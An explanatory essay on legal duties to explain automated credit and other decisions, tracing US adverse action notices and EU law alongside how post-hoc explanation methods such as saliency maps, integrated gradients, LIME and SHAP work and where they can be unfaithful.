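# Legal duties to explain automated decisions and the growth of unreliable explanation methods

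## What it means to explain an automated decision

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes how an Austrian mobile telephone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated assessment that rated her credit as too poor, carried out by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells such assessments.

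Her refusal was an automated decision, meaning one that software makes about a person with little or no human judgement. Lenders, employers and public agencies make many such decisions, and since the 1970s a growing body of law has required them to give reasons. An American creditor must give a refused applicant a statement of specific reasons, called an adverse action notice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the high-risk AI systems it lists, which include credit scoring and recruitment tools. Over the same decades, the software changed from scorecards that a clerk could add up to models that nobody can follow by reading them. Researchers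 built other software to explain these models, and they have argued ever since about whether the explanations are true.

### What a refused applicant could want to know

CK could want several different things from an explanation, and a one-sentence explanation will rarely provide them all. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three aims for the affected person: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change to get a better result next time. A regulator or court has a further purpose, to check the system itself.

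To understand the refusal, CK needed to know which facts about her counted and how they produced her score. Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". This described the system's logic, but an Austrian court found that she still could not understand how the company had arrived at her score.

People contest decisions that have already been made. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that the decision be revoked. For example, if a person's credit file contains a debt that belongs to a stranger with the same name, she needs to know about the debt to contest a decision based on it.

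Some explanations help a person learn what to change to get a different decision in future, without questioning the decision already made. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 and would have received it at £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues hoped such statements would also help people contest decisions, but Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. The statement about £45,000 can be true without revealing that a stranger's debt is in the applicant's file, because a higher income would have outweighed that debt.

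An authority that checks a system has to ask about all the applicants, not only about CK. Huang and Grote discuss this as a matter of justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all for such decisions. Experts have to answer that from the model's track record and audits, and the organisations that build and use the model bear the burden of proof. But when an applicant contests a single decision, she has to find the error herself.

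Checking an automated decision also requires material that few applicants could understand. An expert appointed by the Vienna court in CK's case wanted the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, the intervals within which different data earn the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice later held that a complex formula alone is not an intelligible explanation to the person concerned. The Vienna court wanted this much detail because the information CK had received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. She could see that the two conflicted, but she had no way to find out what procedure had actually been used.

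American law assigns several of these purposes to one short document, the adverse action notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) recounts that Congress wanted the notice to discourage discrimination, on the theory that creditors who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate, and to educate applicants so that they could improve an application or correct a mistake. A notice that serves one of these aims well could still serve the other badly.

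### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

Most modern decisions of this kind rely on a trained model. A model is a calculation that takes in facts about a person and returns a number, such as the probability that she will repay a loan. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the quantities inside the model. It goes through the records of thousands of past customers and adjusts those quantities until the model's outputs match, as closely as possible, what the customers went on to do.

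Suppose a lender trains a model that turns out to be very simple. Every applicant starts with 100 points. The model subtracts 15 for each change of address in the last three years and 10 if the application arrived between midnight and 5 a.m. It does not use income. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 65. An applicant who has moved twice in the last three years and applies at 2 a.m. scores 60, so the lender refuses the application.

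Anyone can redo that sum, so the lender's model is readable, meaning that its own computation serves as the explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a strict test in which a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies much the same test to decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no questions, and limits their depth so that they pass it.

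Training can also produce several hundred trees whose answers the computer adds together, or a deep network with millions of interacting quantities. Even when nothing about such a complex model is secret, its owner can print out every number and still be unable to say why the applicant scored 60. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for these models and for models that are merely proprietary. The two need different remedies. Dun & Bradstreet pleaded trade secrecy against CK, and a court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, but disclosure would not make a deep network understandable.

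The type of model does not determine whether people can understand it. Lipton points out that a linear model with a vast number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) also does not classify every linear regression or every tree as readable. Even a short formula can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether its inputs also include old age and infancy.

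An organisation that owes explanations can use a readable model, or it can keep a complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate procedure produces after the model has been built. Some procedures return a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. Others fit a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one. Lipton contrasts the two approaches with the questions "how does the model work?" for readable models and "what else can the model tell me?" for post-hoc explanations. He also notes that people explain their own decisions post hoc, without access to the workings of their brains, and that others still find these accounts useful.

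Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use only readable models, because their explanations match what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept the distinction but warn that someone has to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that reading.

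Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. Some account for one applicant's score, while others describe how the model treats all applicants. The invented lender's points table does both, but a complex model needs separate explanations. A ranking of the inputs that matter most on average may be irrelevant to CK's score, which could have depended on something unusual about her. She needs an explanation of her own score, and the regulator mostly needs an explanation of the whole model.

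### Faithful, plausible and informative explanations

Suppose the invented lender tells its applicant that her income is too low. She will probably believe it, because lenders do care about income, but it is false. The model does not use income, so a pay rise would leave her on 60 points. Now suppose the lender tells her that she applied at two in the morning and that it would have accepted her at noon. She may well take this for a joke, but it is true, because at noon she would have had 70 points.

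An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it seems reasonable to its reader. The letter about income is only plausible, and the letter about the hour is only faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for often conflating the two properties. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

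The letter about income could be an honest mistake. If people who move often also tend to earn little, an analyst who cannot see the points table could fit a surrogate model to the lender's past decisions, with income among its inputs, and reproduce most of the refusals. Its explanation for those refusals would then be low income. Rudin describes the same mechanism in criminal justice. A model may predict rearrest from age and criminal history alone, but because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate can mimic its predictions with a rule about race. She suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Her suspicion is unconfirmed because the COMPAS formula is not public.

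Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness has to work on the model itself, usually by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes.

Such tests can disagree, as the invented lender shows. Suppose the explanation is "she applied at night". One kind of test removes the stated reason and checks whether the decision changes. With a daytime application she has 70 points and gets the loan, so the explanation passes. Another kind keeps only the stated reason and checks whether the decision stays the same. Without the two moves she has 90 points and gets the loan, so the same explanation fails. The letter about income fails both tests. Shanklin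 and colleagues show that several established measures conflict in this way, and argue that the choice between them depends on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

A faithful explanation may still not be worth having. The lender could truthfully write that the applicant's score fell below its threshold, but she could have guessed that. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, observe that a method can meet the usual criteria and still produce correct trivialities. They call an explanation informative only if it leaves a simpler set of candidate models than the decision alone does. Rudin gives an example using saliency maps, which are feature attributions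 drawn as heat maps over an image. For a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but neither explains why it chose "Siberian husky".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), following the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, argues that even an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person who receives it cannot use it, for example to challenge the decision or have an error corrected.

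### The claim about legal demand

Lipton asked in 2016, with the GDPR newly adopted, how anyone could prove a legally required explanation correct and "not merely appeasing". That question leads to a larger claim, that legal demand for explanations favoured tools that met the demand without giving anyone understanding. The claim has three parts, each of which could be wrong while the others hold: that the law raised the demand for explanation software, that the software was unfaithful, and that organisations and regulators accepted it anyway because of the form of the legal duty.

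Engineers' own needs could also explain the demand for explanation methods. Wachter and colleagues remarked in 2017 that machine learning researchers were mainly concerned with debugging and with showing programmers which features mattered. Tools for these purposes might have spread without any statute, in which case the law only added to existing demand.

Whether the tools were unfaithful depends partly on how much unfaithfulness matters. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model as a "unicorn", because any approximation loses information and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Showing that the tools were unfaithful therefore requires evidence that they fail on the kinds of model, and for the purposes, for which people rely on them, not just counterexamples. Opinion is still divided. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that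 current single-case methods could be appropriate under the AI Act. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores post-hoc tools against the Act's provisions. It rates SHAP, a widely used family of feature attribution methods, among those that support highly faithful explanations of single decisions, but adds that a good score does not guarantee compliance.

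The argument depends most on its claim about the form of the duty, which is also the hardest part to establish. A person who receives a statement of reasons but has no access to the model can judge only whether the statement seems reasonable. The organisation that owes her the statement usually chooses the method that generates it, and its interests may conflict with hers. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough for such an organisation to arrive at ones that nobody can contest, even without trying to game a particular method. But lax enforcement or the lack of anything better would also have led to the acceptance of unreliable methods. If the form of the duty is the cause, a duty that required a readable model, or gave an inspector access to the complex one, should have led organisations to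 adopt different tools.

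## Reasons for refused credit before machine learning, 1970 to 2015

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when they relied on a loan officer's judgement or on a table of points that the officer could add up. How the duty worked then matters to the claim about legal demand, because explanation software could not have caused the shortcomings of the notices lenders sent in those early years.

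### From naming the source to giving reasons

The first federal duty, in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, was narrow. A lender that refused an applicant wholly or partly because of a credit bureau's report had to tell her so and give her the bureau's name and address, but did not have to say what in the report had counted against her. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit explained that the name and address allowed her to ask the bureau what its file on her contained. The Act also covers insurance and employment, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes.

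The U.S. Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance, and added a right to reasons. The conference report, preserved in the White House file *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), shows that this right came from the Senate and that the House bill had no equivalent. The negotiators tightened the Senate's text to require that a statement of reasons contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

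Under the amended Act, a creditor must tell an applicant its decision within thirty days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses, it must either send its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Act's term for a refusal, "adverse action", also covers revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and declining to lend substantially the amount requested. An applicant can sue for her actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000.

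The duty to give reasons took effect in March 1977, but it was not entirely new. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the detailed rules, had issued its first Regulation B in October 1975. Its *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977) records that in 1976 the Board excused creditors from giving reasons for refusing more than $100,000 of business credit, which implies that the regulation already required reasons for smaller amounts.

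Congress wanted the notices to educate applicants as well as to deter discrimination. The Senate committee's report, quoted by the Fifth Circuit, gives examples of what an applicant might usefully learn, such as that she had lived in the area too briefly, had recently changed jobs or was already overextended. A government consumer affairs lawyer argued in a memo in the White House file that the new notice would also make the 1970 Act more useful, because an applicant who knew why she was refused would know what to look for in the credit bureau's file. He expected the extra cost to be negligible, since nearly all the creditors concerned already had to send notices under the 1970 Act.

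The Federal Reserve Board (1999) described the benefits more cautiously, writing that the notice enables "some recipients" to identify and remedy credit problems and "may also help detect" unlawful discrimination. Detecting discrimination from a notice is difficult, because an applicant told that her income was too low cannot see whether the lender accepted other people with the same income.

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B now sets out what a notice must contain. It was section 202.9 until 2011, when rulemaking passed from the Board to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as the Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) explains. The statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the "principal reason(s)". A creditor cannot merely cite its internal standards or policies, or write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, according to the text reproduced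 in *Reg B adverse action*, a post on BankersOnline.

### How a scorecard produces a decision and its reasons

Creditors in this period used two kinds of system, which the Fifth Circuit calls judgmental and credit scoring. In a judgmental system, an employee judges whether the applicant will repay from factors such as income, home ownership, length of employment and credit references. In a credit scoring system, the creditor uses a scorecard to make that assessment.

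A scorecard is a points table with a cut-off, like the invented lender's. An analyst sets the points for each possible answer on the application by comparing past borrowers who repaid with those who did not. Ten years in the same job might earn 30 points, and six months might earn 8.

Such a table does not show which factor was the reason for a refusal. Every factor may have added points, and the applicant failed because the total was too low. To identify a reason, the lender has to compare the applicant's points on each factor with a reference value, called a baseline.

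The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

These two methods can give different answers. Suppose a scorecard has only two factors, income and payment history, and the lender accepts anyone with at least 45 points. An applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for payment history, a total of 30, so the lender refuses her.

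| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants near the cut-off | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Payment history | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |

The applicant's main problem is income if she is compared with all applicants, but payment history if she is compared with those near the cut-off. Both answers follow from the same scorecard, and she could check either one if she had the points table and the averages. Even when a model is fully readable, a refusal has no single main reason until someone chooses a baseline. Later attribution methods such as SHAP also involve this choice.

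This lender could list both factors. If there were a dozen factors and room for only four reasons, the choice of baseline could determine which factors the applicant learns about. The commentary forbids a creditor to omit any factor that was a principal reason. But it allows either method, and any other that produces substantially similar results, so the creditor has some control over which factors count as principal.

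Comparing an applicant with those who only just qualified does not necessarily show her how to succeed next time. In this example, raising her payment history to the average for applicants near the cut-off would bring her to 42 points, and the lender would still refuse her. Raising her income to the average for all applicants would bring her to exactly 45. Neither method is designed to find the change that would reverse the decision, so a notice can give a correct main reason without telling the applicant what would be enough.

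The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does not set the number of reasons a creditor must give, but it considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor also does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the creditor may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The commentary requires very little detail, but it is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must relate to factors that the creditor actually scored or considered, even if the applicant may not see what they have to do with creditworthiness. If the scorecard gave an applicant few points for the age of her car, the notice must give "age of automobile" as a reason. The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

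If a lender scores an application and then has an employee review it, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score fell in a grey band and the employee then refused the application, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender also cannot satisfy the rule by passing on the main factors behind a credit bureau's score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose those factors separately when it has used such a score, but they explain the bureau's calculation and not necessarily the lender's decision.

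### What refused applicants learned

In September 1980 Terry Fischl applied for a $12,000 loan to buy a BMW. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), a car finance company, refused him. Its credit supervisor thought his credit history was too short and too thin, with no record of sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. Its letter to him gave the reason as "credit references are insufficient". GMAC had also obtained a credit bureau report, but it marked the part of the letter about outside information "disclosure inapplicable".

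Fischl's credit report wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as past employment and described an account in good standing as a credit inquiry. He learned GMAC's more specific reasons only by telephoning the company. Soon afterwards, a bank lent him the same amount at a lower interest rate. The Fifth Circuit held that the reason in GMAC's letter was misleading, or at best too vague, because it did not help him improve his application, correct errors or guard against discrimination. The court also held that the telephone calls did not make up for the defective letter.

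The trial court had ruled for GMAC, partly because the wording resembled an entry on the Federal Reserve Board's sample form. That form listed nineteen reasons, such as "insufficient income" and "length of employment", and left a space for others. The Act protected creditors who followed the Board's rules in good faith, which gave them a reason to use its list. The Board warned in 1983 that creditors should not just choose the closest reason on the form. For example, a lender that looked only at bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

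GMAC's decision came from an employee's judgement, so a complex model did not cause the letter's vagueness. *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, shows that the rules allowed similarly vague reasons for a decision made with a scorecard. J.C. Penney had refused Sara Higgins a credit card because her score was too low. When she asked why, the retailer named "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". She wrote twice more and received identical form letters that added little.

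Higgins argued that she could not have known that the scoring system preferred applicants with checking accounts to those with only savings accounts. The court expected her to work out that her savings account was the problem. It called the question close but ruled for the retailer, relying on the Board's guidance that a creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted. It wrote that it would probably have found a violation without the regulations.

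The court also remarked that Penney "could have easily provided" more detail. Penney could have told Higgins in one more sentence that a checking account earned more points. The retailer had a reason that people could understand, but the rule still allowed it to send an uninformative notice. This supports the part of the larger claim that concerns the form of the duty.

Still, the first reason in the notice led Higgins to dispute that she had a history of late payments, which is the kind of challenge Congress had wanted to make possible. Two lawsuits cannot establish what most notices were like, but they show that a creditor could comply without giving an applicant her points, the cut-off or even the direction in which a factor had counted.

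An applicant who sued, or an enforcement agency, could obtain information that the notice did not contain. The U.S. Congress provided in 1976 that nothing in the Act prevents a court or agency from using its ordinary procedures to order disclosure of a creditor's credit-granting standards.

### Whether the duty kept lenders to simple models

Some of the rules suited scorecards especially well, because both accepted ways of choosing reasons need a separate score for each factor, which a scorecard supplies automatically. A model that combines its inputs in complicated ways may have no such scores, so a lender using one would have had to find another method and show that its results were substantially similar.

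The rules on age added a further incentive. Congress allowed a scoring system to consider age only if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound" and did not assign a negative value to an elderly applicant's age. The Federal Reserve Board reported in 1977 that its regulation set technical requirements for developing and validating such systems. The regulation also barred lenders from giving anyone aged 62 or over fewer points for age than the most favoured younger group. A lender can check this by reading one row of a scorecard, but the check is much harder if the effect of age depends on many other inputs. These requirements applied to the model itself, unlike the notice duty, which applied to what the lender told the applicant afterwards.

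The notice duty did not lead lenders to adopt scorecards. The 1976 Act that created the statutory right to reasons also regulated "any empirically derived credit system", so such systems evidently already existed. Limited data and computing power may also explain why lenders kept to simple models. The duty never required a readable model. It applied to loan officers, whose reasoning nobody could inspect, and the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* recounts that regulators later confirmed it covers "complex algorithms".

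Better evidence would come from lenders' records of models they rejected, or from a comparison between consumer lending and the large business loans that the Board exempted in 1976. If lenders with similar data and computers had used more complex models where they did not have to give reasons, the duty would be a likely cause of the difference. The statutes, the commentary and the two judgments offer no such comparison, so they support only the weaker conclusion that the rules suited scorecards and gave lenders already using them some reason to continue.

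## The explanation methods and how they work, 2013 to 2017

A scorecard gives a separate score for each factor, but a deep network or a large set of decision trees returns only a total. Between 2013 and 2017, researchers published several methods for working out each input's share of the total after training. The earliest dealt with photographs rather than credit.

### Saliency maps

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel in a photograph and returns a score for each label it has learned, such as "dog" or "guitar". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score for one label. In a linear model this is easy, because each pixel has a fixed weight and a large weight means a large influence. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but a linear model can approximate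 it for images that differ very little from the photograph:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here I is an image, I₀ is the photograph, S_c is the score for label c, and b is a constant. The list of weights w is the gradient of the score. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter.

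To draw a saliency map, a computer runs the photograph through the network and then works backwards from the label's score to the pixels. Training uses the same backward calculation, but here the network's weights don't change. The computer drops the signs of the resulting numbers, keeps the largest of each pixel's three numbers (one per colour), and draws the results as a heat map. The maps are very quick to produce because they need only one backward pass.

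Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest values to lie on the object, and they used the maps to find objects in a public competition. With five guesses per photograph, their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network trained only on labels, with no information about where the objects were. But a map can locate the object without showing what the network relied on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that an object's surroundings can also contribute to a prediction, such as a leaf in a photograph of a butterfly. If a network recognises butterflies partly by leaves, a faithful map has to include the leaf, and a test based on the butterfly's outline will count that as a mistake.

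Günther and colleagues note that raw gradients often give noisy maps, and other researchers looked for cleaner ones. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced guided backpropagation. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), this method sets to zero the signal passing back through any unit that had a negative value during the prediction or makes a negative contribution on the way back. *Grad-CAM* (2016) instead follows the gradients back only to the network's last image-processing layer, which gives a coarse map of the regions that matter for a label. A shorter paper, also titled *Grad-CAM* (2016), combines the two methods and reports that the resulting maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions.

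A cleaner map is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful, and later experiments tested its faithfulness separately.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a tiny network that has only one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$$

Suppose a model scores applicants only on how long they have held their jobs. The score rises from 0 to 1 over the first year and then stays at 1. An applicant with two years in her job scores 1, but the gradient at that point is 0 because slightly more or less time would not change her score. A gradient explanation would therefore attribute none of the score to her time in the job, even though she would have scored 0 without it. Guided backpropagation has the same fault. Many deep networks contain units that compute a maximum, so their scores can flatten in the same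 way.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, compares the actual input x with a baseline x′ that represents the absence of a signal. The computer moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients it finds along the way, and multiplies the average for each input by the distance that input has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

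For the applicant with two years in her job and a baseline of zero years, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the difference between her score and the baseline's.

With several inputs, the attributions always add up to that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and consider it valuable when the score's numeric value matters, for example when a model sets insurance premiums from people's credit data. In practice, a computer takes 20 to 300 steps along the line, and the developer can check that the attributions add up to the difference.

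The result still depends on the baseline. If the same applicant is compared with someone who has held a job for one year, her job history gets 0, because both of them score 1. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. Even in a photograph of a black cat, the formula then gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, because it matches the baseline.

In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan justified their method, integrated gradients, by axioms, properties that they thought any attribution should have, because they could not find an experiment that isolated the method's own errors. For example, if a network's score drops after someone blanks out the pixels that an explanation marked as important, the explanation may be right, or the network may never have seen an image with blanked-out pixels.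 One axiom requires that two networks with identical outputs for every input receive identical attributions. Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violated it.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and it offers four new sets of axioms that do uniquely identify the method. Such proofs establish which properties a method has, but not whether those properties help a person who receives the explanation.

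The method did help engineers. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a network for classifying questions treated the word "charles" as a sign that the answer would be yes or no. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. But they acknowledged that they had not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network". By coincidence, the GDPR uses almost the same words to describe what people are entitled to know about.

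### LIME

Gradient methods need access to a model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. LIME fits a small linear surrogate model to the complex model's behaviour around one case.

The analyst first describes the case as a list of components that a person can understand, such as the words in a message or patches of a photograph. The computer makes thousands of variants of the case by switching off randomly chosen components, and runs the model on each one. It gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. Finally, it looks for the linear model that best reproduces the outputs while using only a few components:

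$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

In this formula, f is the complex model and g is the surrogate. Each variant z has a list z′ of which components are still on. D is the distance between the variant and the original case x, and σ sets how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity, in practice by limiting the surrogate to K components. The computer picks those K components and then calculates their weights by least squares.

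The invented lender's points table is simple enough that this can be done by hand. The refused applicant had moved twice and applied at 2 a.m. Using those two facts as components gives only four variants, so random sampling is unnecessary.

| Variant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two moves, 2 a.m. | 60 | Refused |
| Two moves, noon | 70 | Accepted |
| No moves, 2 a.m. | 90 | Accepted |
| No moves, noon | 100 | Accepted |

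If the analyst uses LIME to explain the score, the surrogate fits perfectly and assigns −30 to the moves and −10 to the hour. If the analyst instead uses it to explain the decision, coding a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and each change to the application halves a variant's weight, the moves and the hour get 2/3 each. The moves count three times as much as the hour in the first explanation and equally in the second, although the lender and applicant are the same. Both uses of LIME are legitimate, since Ribeiro and colleagues allow the output to be either a probability or a yes-or-no answer.

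The user must also choose the components, what it means to switch one off, the measure of distance, the width σ, the number of variants, the limit K, and the type of surrogate. The width can determine whether an input appears to matter. For the applicant with two years in her job, the slope is 0 if all the variants have more than one year, and positive if they are spread more widely. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LIME because nothing guarantees that the variants extend beyond the flat part of the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting process itself introduces uncertainty into the explanation.

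Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged some limits. A list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour is everywhere. If a model curves sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and showing the user the result.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, claimed that the method could explain any classifier faithfully. The researchers tested this on models of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. This did test faithfulness, but the researchers had the right answers only because the models were simple enough to read. They could not run the same test on a complex model, the kind for which people would need LIME.

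They also tested whether explanations helped people judge models. One model sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data reached 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two models were good at picking the cleaned-data version as the better one, even though it was less accurate on the original messages.

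In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using only photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

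These results support LIME as a tool for developers who can look at many predictions, suspect a fault, and retrain the model. A refused applicant sees only one explanation and cannot do these things, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not test whether LIME would help people in that position.

### SHAP

By 2016 there were several attribution methods, and they gave different results. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a short paper, proposed a common foundation for them.

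 Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then developed it into SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods all explain an output as a sum, with a starting value plus one number for each input that is present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here M is the number of inputs, z′ᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is that input's share. To decide which shares were right, Lundberg and Lee turned to a formula that Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants:

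$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all inputs, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The calculation starts with the average output for all applicants, reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The formula averages the changes for each input over every possible order.

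Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a clean payment record. Half of all applicants have each, independently, so the lender approves a quarter of them. An applicant who has neither gets an output of 0, which is 1/4 below the average, and SHAP divides this difference of −1/4 between the two facts. If the calculation includes her job status first, the expected output falls from 1/4 to 0, and including her payment record changes nothing. In the other order, the payment record accounts for the whole fall. SHAP averages the two orders, so each fact gets −1/8.

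Now suppose the lender approves anyone who has at least one of the two. It then approves three quarters of applicants, and the same calculation gives this applicant −3/8 for each fact. A list of reasons ranked by size would be the same under both policies, with the job and the payment record tied. But she has to fix both problems under the first policy, while fixing either one is enough under the second. A counterfactual explanation would show her whether she has to fix both.

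Lundberg and Lee based their case for the formula on three properties. The shares and the starting value must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get no share. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its share must not fall. They showed that, for a given way of representing absent inputs, only the Shapley formula has all three properties.

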